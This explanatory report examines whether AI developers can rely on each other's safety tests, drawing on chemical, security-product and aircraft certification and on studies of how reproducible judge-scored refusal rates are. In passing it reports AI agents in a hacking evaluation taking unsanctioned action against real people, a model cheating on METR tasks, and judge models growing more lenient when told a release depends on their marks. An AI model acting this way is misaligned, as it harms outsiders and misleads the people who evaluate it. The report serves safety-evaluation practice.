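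A few claims that a model cannot do something need hardly any testing. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, can conclude that it cannot process audio. B could accept that without a test. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe but requires a large margin of safety for such claims, since better software around a model might later make it dangerous. After the Mythos results, the most capable models have no such margin in hacking.

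### Objections to testing everything again

Thorough testing takes more time than testers usually get. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model before its release, while the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. If 200 companies built products on A's model and each had to commission a full set of tests, most of the testing would be rushed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that even a single developer can't run evaluations constantly.

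A small developer's test may also be worse than the one it replaces. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, for example because they have a version of the model without safety training or can train it further. An ordinary customer like B has neither advantage, so if B finds no dangerous ability, its result is weaker evidence that the model is safe than A's.

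Requiring every developer to test again would also spread dangerous test material. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports part of the case for retesting, since it says current tests cannot generally rule out a harmful capability. But it warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. If 200 companies held those methods, a leak from any one company would make the methods available to criminals.

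The tests themselves can do harm. AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic has reported incidents in its own hacking evaluations. A small company would probably have weaker containment than either.

B would also share A's incentive to avoid finding dangers, since a strong attack on its own product might reveal one it cannot fix. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead this work. Their essay is a better argument for B testing the protections around its own product, such as monitoring for accounts that send thousands of emails, than for B repeating A's tests of the model.

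### Repeating a sample and testing what differs

OpenAI already uses a compromise within its own range of models. It treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with more computation running in parallel. It tests Pro separately only where it judges that this setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. OpenAI knows exactly how its two products differ, whereas B would depend on A for a full description of what A tested.

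With that description, B could proceed as follows.

1. B lists every difference between A's configuration and its own, including the instructions, tools, filters, users and purpose.
2. B reruns a sample of A's requests in A's configuration, to confirm that it has the same system and counts failures the same way.
3. B runs a sample in its own configuration, to see whether the differences change the result.
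4. B writes new tests for anything A's tests did not cover, such as innocent-looking marketing emails.

Glazunov and Brand worked in roughly this order. They first reproduced Meta's low score, so they could be fairly sure that the jump to 0.71 came from their changes to the test.

In step 3, B could rerun all 20 failures from A's test and a random sample of 100 of the 480 refusals. Suppose B's configuration has raised the failure rate to 9%, or 45 requests in 500. At least 25 of those must be requests that A's model refused, so B would expect about five new failures among the 100 and have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. One new failure could be chance, since models don't always answer the same way twice, but five would justify running the full list.

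How much B needs to repeat depends on the evidence A offers.

| A's evidence | What B can accept | What B should test |
|---|---|---|
| The model completed a simulated attack | That this version has the ability | Whether B's customers could use it |
| The model failed a simulated attack | That it failed with the tools and attempts A describes | The same task with B's own tools and more attempts |
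| The model complied with 4% of 500 requests | The count, once a sample agrees | A sample in B's configuration, plus new requests for B's product |
| The model refused to produce content that is harmful in itself | Most of the result | A few requests in B's configuration |

The saving is small for an automated list, since B could run all 500 requests cheaply. It would matter much more for expert testing that takes weeks, but repeating a tenth of an expert campaign wouldn't give B a tenth of the evidence, so B has to pay for a new campaign or judge the old one from its records. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers document how they tried to draw out a model's abilities and submit the transcripts to independent review. A reviewer could see from the transcripts whether the testers gave the model a debugger or, as Meta did, a single attempt without reasoning.

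B can also allow for what the testers may have missed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating capability results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. In AISI's simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. A developer building on that model would be wise to plan for an attacker who gets further.

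## How other industries accept each other's tests

Regulators of chemicals, security products and aircraft had to decide whether to accept each other's tests decades before AI developers did. They often accept foreign test results without repeating the tests, following written rules about when to accept them.

### Chemical safety studies

A company that wants to sell a pesticide has to show regulators how it affects animals, skin, eyes and rivers. Without an agreement between countries, it might have to repeat the same animal study for every country where it sells. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, removed much of this repetition. Its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires members to accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratory followed two sets of rules.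 These are the Test Guidelines, now more than 160 methods, which specify how to carry out each test, and the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which specify how a laboratory plans, records and reports a study.

The OECD's slogan is "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". A regulator must accept the study for assessment but decides for itself what the results mean and which studies a company has to submit. One country can therefore approve a pesticide that another bans on the same evidence. If B had the same duty, it would have to accept that A's model complied with 20 of 500 requests, but could still decide that 4% was too high for its product.

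A laboratory that follows GLP does roughly this:

1. It appoints a study director, who is responsible for the whole study and signs a written plan before it starts. The plan names the substance, the test method and any statistics the laboratory will use.
2. It identifies the substance by batch number, purity and composition, and finds out how stable it is. If the company paying for the study supplies the substance, the two agree on a way to verify that it is the right one. Except in short studies, the laboratory keeps a sample of each batch.
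3. Staff record each observation promptly, sign it and date it. If they correct an entry, the original stays legible and they give the reason.
4. Quality assurance staff who did not work on the study inspect it and compare the final report with the raw data.
5. The study director signs the report, accepting responsibility for the data, and states how far the study complied with GLP. The laboratory then archives the records.

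The laboratory also keeps a master schedule of its studies, which an inspector could use to find a study that was never reported. A similar rule would make it harder for A to test ten lists of requests and report only the best result.

The rules did not create enough trust without inspection. In 1989, eight years after the original decision, a second OECD act required countries to set up authorities to inspect laboratories and audit studies. According to the Government of Canada, this act limited the duty of acceptance to data from countries with such authorities. The OECD's *'Outsourcing' of Inspection Functions by GLP Compliance Monitoring Authorities* advises governments to hire outside inspectors only in exceptional cases, mainly as a stopgap for new programmes.

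Countries also check each other's inspectors. According to the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*, every national programme is evaluated on site every ten years. The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *GLP-Newsletter 2025* (2025) reports that evaluators found no deviations from OECD guidelines in Switzerland's programme, and calls the visits an important part of building mutual trust.

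A country outside the OECD joins provisionally and becomes a full participant once its inspection programme passes an OECD evaluation. Seven have joined, including Brazil and India, according to the OECD's *Mutual Acceptance of Data system*. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the scheme saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. Brexit would not affect the acceptance of British studies because the UK had joined the scheme as a country in its own right, according to *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019), by an inspector at the MHRA, the British medicines regulator.

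In this scheme, the laboratory issues the study, the chemical company submits it, and foreign regulators accept it. The laboratory can belong to the company whose chemical it tests, so the scheme depends on inspection rather than on an independent tester. By the same logic, B could accept tests that A ran itself if an inspector B trusted had access to A's records.

Competing chemical companies sometimes rely on each other's studies. In the European Union, companies that register the same substance must share their animal data, and the later ones contribute to the cost. In November 2022, the OECD approved work on guidance for sharing safety data between companies. But the companies sharing data sell the same chemical, and a public authority receives the study. Rival AI developers sell different models, so a result for one model would not show the same thing about another.

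### When a laboratory's data may be false

In early 2020, German authorities were investigating LPT, a testing company. *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020), from Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, reported that one of LPT's sites had lost its operating licence over suspected breaches of animal welfare rules. The media had also reported that LPT manipulated study results. European regulators had used 24 LPT studies, along with more than 900 other studies and publications, to assess the weedkiller glyphosate.

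*AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020), from the Dutch pesticide regulator Ctgb, reports that the group reassessing glyphosate promised to reject LPT's studies if investigators proved fraud or if serious doubts arose about the laboratory's procedures. BfR saw no reason to change the overall assessment. LPT had mainly studied short-term effects and irritation, and had done none of the long-term studies on which the assessment of cancer risk depended. Regulators could do without LPT's studies because they had many others, whereas B has only one figure for A's refusals.

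In a more recent case, the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, told a laboratory in Suzhou, China, in June that the laboratory had copied results from other studies or created false or otherwise invalid data (FDA, 2026). The laboratory tested whether materials in medical devices harm living tissue. The FDA had found identical tissue findings in several rabbit studies of different device parts, identical handwritten records in separate mouse studies, and guinea pig weights that matched those in other reports far too often.

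The laboratory partly blamed a pathologist who had since resigned. The FDA did not accept this, because the study director and the quality assurance unit were also responsible for the data. The FDA found the pattern by comparing many reports, which B could not do with one report from A. A body that received every developer's test logs would have a much better chance of catching copied results.

The FDA has taken stronger action against two other Chinese laboratories. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* states that the agency will reject all study data from both until they adequately address its concerns. It also reports an increase in unreliable data from outside laboratories and reminds manufacturers to verify such results independently before submitting them. These cases show how much a regulator has to do for itself when it cannot rely on a foreign inspection system. They are not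 failures of the OECD scheme, because China does not take part in it.

### Accreditation across borders

Most countries have their own accreditation body, so a buyer in Japan may know nothing about a British laboratory or the body that accredited it. Two international associations dealt with this problem, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers. They merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which began work on 1 January 2026.

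Under these arrangements, accreditation bodies send evaluators to examine each other. Those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own, so the Japanese buyer can rely on the British laboratory without investigating it. Customers and regulators accept the results that laboratories and certifiers issue, but the agreement binds only the accreditation bodies, so a customer can still ask for its own test unless a contract or law prevents it.

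Laboratories also have to show that they get the right answer. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. A common score is

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread the organiser considers tolerable. A score beyond 3 in either direction usually counts as unsatisfactory. If the accepted amount of lead in a water sample is 10 micrograms per litre, the tolerable spread is 0.5 and a laboratory reports 11.6, its score is 3.2, so it has to find out what went wrong. An organiser could do the same with a frozen AI model. If the accepted failure rate were 4% and the tolerable spread one percentage point, a laboratory that reported 9% would score 5. The hard part would be agreeing on the 4%, since chemists can prepare a sample with a known amount of lead but nobody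 can build a model with a known rate of misbehaviour in every setting.

A manufacturer's own laboratory can be accredited after a third party examines it, so a company can give a customer an accredited result for its own product.

### Security products, and why governments narrowed what they accept

Governments buy firewalls, operating systems and smart cards whose security they cannot easily judge. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating such products. A vendor pays an approved laboratory to evaluate a particular version in a particular configuration, and a national certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate. About 30 countries accept these certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, but only some of them issue certificates.

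The members originally accepted certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. A higher level means that the evaluators examined more evidence, not necessarily that the product is more secure. In 2014 the members lowered the limit to the second level, except for evaluations based on a collaborative Protection Profile, for which they kept it at the fourth. Governments, vendors and laboratories write these profiles together, and each profile sets out requirements and tests for one type of product, such as a firewall.

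The members wanted results that buyers could compare and that other laboratories could reproduce. The general method had left evaluators much of the choice of how to test, so two firewalls could earn the same level after quite different tests. AI developers would have the same problem if they accepted certificates for "three weeks of expert testing" without specifying what the experts tried.

European countries have accepted each other's smart card certificates at much higher assurance levels. The few specialist laboratories that test these cards share a catalogue of attacks and a method for scoring each attack's difficulty. This suggests that countries can accept each other's attack testing, even though it depends on skill and judgement, if the testers work closely together. AI experts who look for jailbreaks could build a similar catalogue, though they would have to keep parts of it secret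 and update it often.

Smart cards are also the closest parallel to B's situation as a customer. A card maker usually buys its chip from another company. If the chip is certified, the evaluators of the finished card reuse the results of the chip's evaluation and concentrate on the card maker's software and how it uses the chip. They also check that the card maker followed the chip maker's security instructions. Similarly, A could certify its model on the condition that customers keep the input filter on, and B's evaluator could check that it is on and test only what B had added.

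Certificates do not automatically cover new versions. The vendor has to analyse the changes, and a major change requires a new evaluation. Members can also refuse a certificate on grounds such as national security. In this system, a laboratory and a national body always handle evaluation and certification, so competitors do not certify each other.

### Aircraft before and after the 737 MAX

Under the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, countries accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country's rules meet international minimum standards. Separate agreements between authorities cover the approval of new designs. When Boeing develops an aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates the approval, concentrating on new features and on differences between US and EU rules.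 For an Airbus, the two authorities swap roles, and neither manufacturer approves the other's aircraft.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA approved it later that month. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

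The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities reported that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of the software. EASA's approval therefore rested partly on the FAA's work, which rested partly on Boeing's, though the two approvals looked independent from outside. B could make the same mistake by counting two auditors' reports as separate evidence when both auditors had relied on A's own tests.

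After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then declined to rely on the FAA for the aircraft's return to service. It reviewed the design itself, including parts it had previously left to the FAA, and carried out its own test flights. EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and China's regulator cleared it in December 2021.

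The authorities kept mutual recognition, but EASA said it would examine American designs more closely. The change was expensive for airlines and Boeing, which is partly why recognition gives an issuer such a strong reason to protect its reputation. EASA could do the extra work itself because it had kept its own engineers and test pilots. An AI developer that stopped testing once it accepted other companies' certificates might have nobody left who could judge a suspicious one.

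### Which conditions AI meets

No competitors in the four schemes accept each other's results without a third party. European chemical companies come closest when they share data on the same substance, as do card makers when they reuse the certificate of a chip they have bought. In both cases, the result concerns something the two companies have in common. These precedents are therefore much more useful to a customer that builds on A's model than to a rival that wants to use A's model as a reference.

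The schemes have five conditions in common, and AI meets them unevenly.

| Condition | In other industries | In frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed object | A chemical batch, a product version or an aircraft design | Partly met: a developer can freeze and hash the weights, but the system around them often changes |
| An agreed method | OECD Test Guidelines, Protection Profiles, design rules | Mostly missing: developers share some tests, but have no widely accepted standard with a pass mark for dangerous abilities |
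| Comparisons between laboratories | Proficiency tests, shared attack scoring for smart cards | Mostly missing: occasional joint exercises, but no routine programme with consequences for a laboratory that fails |
| Inspection | Government inspectors, and evaluators who check accreditors and inspectors | Partly met: some companies invite outside assessors in, but no recognised body inspects every developer's test practice |
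| A right to refuse | Rejection of a laboratory's studies, exceptions for national security, EASA's own review | Fully met: no developer has promised to accept anything |

Being able to refuse another party's tests means little unless there are tests you have to accept. Under the OECD scheme, a regulator that rejects a study that followed the rules violates a binding decision. Developer B has no such duty and can ignore developer A's 4% figure for any reason, so A gains little by spending money on a better record.

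AI models are easier to retest than chemicals in one respect. A chemist has to monitor a batch's purity and stability, and a stored sample can decay, but an AI developer can keep an exact copy of its model for years. An inspector could test that copy again if given access to it.

### Extending accreditation networks to AI

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that ILAC and IAF already provide the infrastructure for mutual recognition, "but they must be extended to AI". They want certification to cover both a company's management system and its products, and they want governments and other large buyers to favour certified systems. A certified company would pay for less duplicate testing and could enter foreign markets more easily. Google's philanthropic arm funded the report.

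The strongest argument for this plan is that the institutions it needs already exist. The checks that accreditors run on laboratories apply to AI testing as well as to water testing, and accredited certifiers already audit AI developers' management systems. A new organisation would need years to earn as much trust, judging by the OECD scheme, which took eight years to add compulsory inspection.

The plan is much weaker on product tests. An accreditor can confirm that a laboratory followed its method for counting refusals, but not that the method predicts harm. It also cannot run a useful proficiency test until laboratories agree on what counts as a right answer. The Common Criteria members had a recognition network but still cut back what they accepted, because the tests behind equal certificates were not comparable. Adding AI laboratories to an accreditation network before anyone has settled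 the tests could lead to the same result.

Faveri and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Formal standards develop slowly, so the largest companies may make their own practices the norm first. Countries classify AI risks in incompatible ways, and the competing certification schemes have neither mutual recognition agreements nor common assessment criteria. Governments may also prefer to keep their own rules for strategic reasons. They propose developing standards faster and more openly, as engineers did for the internet's basic protocols, and testing and updating them along the way. It is somewhat encouraging that the OECD has amended its Test Guidelines almost every year, but its experts were adding methods for tests that toxicologists already understood. AI testers still disagree about what many of their results mean.

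An international network also needs competent national inspectors, and many countries lack them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. The report calls for countries to coordinate model evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. If only a few countries can inspect AI laboratories, the others could join provisionally under the OECD's approach, and members would accept results from their laboratories once their inspectors had passed an evaluation.

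## Whether two testers of the same model get the same result

If an independent laboratory repeated A's test and found that the model complied with 9% of the requests instead of 4%, both testers could still be competent and honest. They might have worded their instructions to the judge model differently, or disagreed about whether a partial answer counts as compliance.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

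*Repeatability* is agreement between repeated tests by one tester, and *reproducibility* is agreement between tests by different testers. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high gives repeatable readings, but an accurate scale will not reproduce them.

A standard formula combines the two. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of results from their mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures their typical spread. When different testers measure the same model,

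total variance = within-tester variance + between-tester variance

Within-tester variance comes from chance, such as which requests are on the list and how the model words an answer. Between-tester variance comes from choices that each tester keeps fixed, such as the judge model and its instructions. Sending more requests reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of those choices. A tester working alone cannot detect the effect of its own choices, because all its results share them.

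### Why more requests do not settle the 4%

For 20 failures in 500 requests, the standard deviation from chance is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or 0.88 percentage points. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval to turn a low failure rate into a range. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of requests and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

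This gives the range of 2.6% to 6.1% used earlier, which includes B's 5% limit. If chance were the only problem, A could solve it by testing more. With 200 failures in 5,000 requests, the range would narrow to 3.5%–4.6%, entirely below the limit.

Now assume that testers' choices also make their results differ, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Test | Spread from chance | Spread from testers' choices | Total spread |
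|---|---|---|---|
| One tester, 500 requests | 0.88 points | 4 points | 4.1 points |
| One tester, 5,000 requests | 0.28 points | 4 points | 4.0 points |
| Average of four testers, 125 requests each | 0.88 points | 2 points | 2.2 points |

Using ten times as many requests barely changes the total error. Dividing the original 500 requests among four testers almost halves it, provided that the four make their choices independently. If they all copy the same judge instructions, the error stays about the same as with one tester.

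The 4-point spread is an assumption, and a real spread around 4% would be lopsided because a failure rate cannot fall below zero. Experiments on some of the choices suggest how large the spread could be.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then marked the same answers under 12 sets of instructions that shared one definition of harm. The instructions varied in whether they told the judge to examine an answer claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings that were supposed to mean the same thing.

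| Model tested | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate | Standard deviation over the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 0.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 4.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 6.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 6.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 8.8 points |

Most of the movement came from rewording rather than from the change of approach. DeepSeek V3's rate moved by as much as 20.1 points between wordings that Zhang meant to be equivalent. One of the stricter wordings called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", and a milder one called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

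Under one wording, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 both had a failure rate of 3.9%, almost the same as A's 4%. Under another wording, GPT-4.1 had 5.2% and Kimi K2.5 had 17.7%. A's model could resemble either, and B cannot tell which from the 4% alone. A model that scores 4% could therefore have the assumed spread of 4 points, but GPT-4.1's results show that this assumption could also be far too high.

Copyright requests made up a quarter of the list and accounted for much of the difference in results. Their failure rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 sets of instructions, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and none for harassment. This is not surprising, since people also disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text does harm.

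The rankings varied less than the rates. DeepSeek V3 ranked worst under every wording, but models in the middle often changed places. The experiment doesn't show which wording was right, because Zhang had no human judgments to compare them with.

Telling a judge the purpose of a test can also affect its marks. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models mark each of 1,520 fixed answers four times, changing only one sentence in the instructions. That sentence either did not mention consequences or stated that the judge's marks could lead to the tested model being retrained, shut down or released.

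The largest effect appeared when a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 judged subtly harmful answers. It rated 33.1% of them unsafe when its instructions didn't mention consequences, and 23.3% when it was told that high marks would lead to the tested model's release to millions of users. The researchers had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter. A keyword search of 4,560 pieces of the judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a tester who read the reasoning would probably not notice the effect.

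The general tendency toward leniency is less certain. Gupta and colleagues report it in 58 of 72 comparisons, but that count includes some in which nothing changed. The shift was also smaller for openly harmful answers. Even so, a developer that tells its judge that a launch depends on the marks might report a lower failure rate than a laboratory that does not.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

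Two testers can see a model do the same thing and report very different figures because they score it differently. In June 2026 METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

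METR's estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and 270 hours, about 24 times as long, if they count as successes. Leaving the attempts out gives a figure in between. More testing would not close this gap. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it had already warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A developer that wants to know whether the model can do a week's work unaided would reach opposite conclusions from the lowest and highest figures.

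Refusal tests have a similar problem with partial answers. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sorted the responses of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to harmful requests into refusals (83.1%), partial answers (10.9%) and full compliance (5.9%). If partial answers count as failures, the failure rate is nearly 17% instead of 6%. A would have to tell B how it counted them.

### Chance in the model's answers

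Larsen's main experiment tested how chance affects a model's answers to harmful requests. A language model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using four temperatures and five seeds. Each model therefore answered each request 20 times, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

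Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received different labels under different settings. At temperature 1.0, changing the seed alone altered the label for 13% to 24% of requests. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, 5% to 12% of labels changed. Larsen attributes these remaining changes to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge. Copyright requests were again by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm were the most stable.

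These changes matter a lot when studying a single request, but they partly cancel out in a total. If A reran its 500 requests under the same settings, the number of failures would vary by chance with a standard deviation of at most about 4.4, or 0.88 percentage points. This is a maximum because many requests are nearly certain to be refused and add almost no variation. A tester can reduce the variation from seeds by repeating the test, but repetition won't remove a difference caused by the two testers using different temperatures. The four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones might give more consistent results.

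*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) tested some of the newest models. It offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of game tokens and an even chance of winning 20 tokens or nothing, and estimated the guaranteed amount that each model treated as equal in value to the gamble. It put each choice to the model 50 times, then changed details that should make no difference, including the order of the options, the format of the reply, 37 rewordings and 31 irrelevant additions.

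The estimates for three of the four current models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, hardly changed. Their standard deviations over repeated runs were at most 0.034 tokens, and no change of detail moved an estimate by more than 0.185 tokens. For Claude Opus 5, the standard deviation was 0.312 tokens, and the estimate moved by 1.459 tokens depending on whether the choices came together or one at a time. The paper describes Opus 5 as more stable than the others, but these figures measure spread, so it was the least stable of the four.

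Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are more consistent because they calculate which option pays more on average. That calculation has one right answer and a borderline request for harmful advice does not, so the study is weak evidence that the same models would refuse consistently.

### Tests in which another model asks the questions

Some safety tests, like Anthropic's half of the 2025 pilot, use an auditor model to question the tested model and a judge model to score the conversation. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each of the three models affects the score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The study used eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law, with models of several sizes in each role. Some of the tested models had their refusals removed.

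The effect sizes are partial eta squared values, which compare a factor's effect with the variation that remains once the other factors have been set aside, so they need not add up to one. The tested model had the largest value, 0.52, followed by the auditor at 0.28 and the judge at 0.25. The results therefore depended mainly on the model the test was meant to measure, but the choice of auditor and judge also had a substantial effect.

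Gautam and colleagues found that when reliable judges disagreed, it was mostly about how high the scores should be overall. This disagreement largely cancels out if one tester scores two models and reports the difference. Changing the auditor also changed the differences between models, because some auditors probe harder than others. Very small judges were unusable. The smallest gave a mild or passing mark to 44% of the conversations that a frontier model rated as serious failures.

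They conclude that ten repeated runs settle a score to within about one point, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. For a model with its refusals intact, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, and the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. But they drew the nine runs from the same ten, and removing one run from ten moves the average by only a ninth of that run's distance from it, which is 0.9 points for a run 8.3 points away. If single runs vary as much as the 8.3 suggests, the average of ten new runs would typically miss the long-run average by nearly three points.

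### The institutes' joint tests

The best evidence on whether separate testers agree comes from governments. Ten of them, including the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. As of November 2026, the network had published three joint testing exercises.

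In the pilot of October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after correction | SQuAD 2.0 |
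|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 points | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |

The British and American institutes reported uncertainties of 0.3 to 0.6 points for their own scores, far smaller than the gaps between institutes. To explain the mathematics gap, the three institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much reasoning they allowed the model. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after they dealt with both differences.

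The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The institutes had deliberately written different instructions, and the Americans had spent extra time improving theirs and asked the model to reason step by step. Since no one had made an error, the institutes suggested reporting the range of scores over several sets of instructions. They also discussed registering the method before a test and agreeing in advance on how to report negative results.

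This 4.7-point spread is close to the 4 points assumed for A's test. But it comes from only three testers and a reading test, so it makes the assumption plausible without confirming it.

The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, examined whether results change with the language of the test (Singapore AISI, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

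The third and largest exercise covered agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both of its parts in full. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran two agents through 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages. Staff at other institutes translated the tasks and marked the results, and two judge models also marked them.

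UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with the human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people tended to mark a fail, while some judges tended to mark a pass. The human markers also differed from one another. Some always chose pass or fail, while others were quicker to mark a case as impossible to assess. The report gives two English pass rates for the same agent, about 57% in the Canadian contribution and 60% in the French one.

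The institutes' first instructions to the judges listed only ways to fail. Some successful results were flagged as failures, so the institutes added definitions of success. The instructions also asked the judge to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. In its own variation, France replaced that question with one about whether the agent's tools had worked. Korea reran one agent at 11 temperatures, five times each, and found no significant difference in safety.

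For the part on hacking, the British and Australian institutes and the European Commission's AI Office tested two open models on 119 practice problems. They agreed on the same starting settings: temperature 0.7, ten attempts at each problem, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a shared set of basic tools. Each institute then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and when they removed a tool, the agent usually found a workaround.

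Temperature mattered for one of the two models, but the report is inconsistent about which. Its detailed analysis shows that Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F was largely unaffected, whereas its summary of findings gives the reverse. The detailed figures suggest that Model E was the one affected.

Faults in the tests were a larger problem. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. One problem gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Two institutes that ran this problem would agree with each other, but both would underestimate the model.

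For about half of the problems in the easier of the two sets, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A tester who counts a problem as solved after one success in ten attempts will therefore report a much higher score than one who averages the attempts. The uncertainty in the average fell over the first five attempts but hardly fell after that.

These exercises provide less evidence about reproducibility than their scale suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Many of the other members contributed tasks, translations or marks. In the fraud tests, Singapore produced nearly all the results, so the markers' disagreements were about how to score one tester's output. In the hacking tests, the institutes deliberately used different settings, so it would be hard to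 tell whether a difference in results came from the institute or the setting. The 2024 pilot was the only exercise in which several institutes ran the same test on the same model and published their scores side by side, and it covered mathematics, reading and languages, not safety.

Singapore and Korea have since worked more closely together. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they combined their scenarios, agent software and scoring criteria to test how agents handle private data in 12 routine tasks.

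### How close a fixed protocol could bring two testers

If two testers send the same 500 requests to the same model version, with the same settings, judge model and judge instructions, their results should differ only by chance. If the failure rate is near 4%, the two results should be within about 2.4 points of each other 19 times out of 20. A laboratory that got 9% under A's exact conditions would have good reason to suspect that something else had changed, perhaps the model itself.

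B can look for the cause of such a gap in stages. It first scores A's saved answers with its own judge. If this gives 9%, the two disagree about scoring, and people can read the disputed answers. If it gives 4%, B sends A's requests to the model again with A's settings. If the rate is now higher, that suggests a different model version, a missing filter or an undisclosed setting. B needs A's log for these checks, which is another reason for A to keep one.

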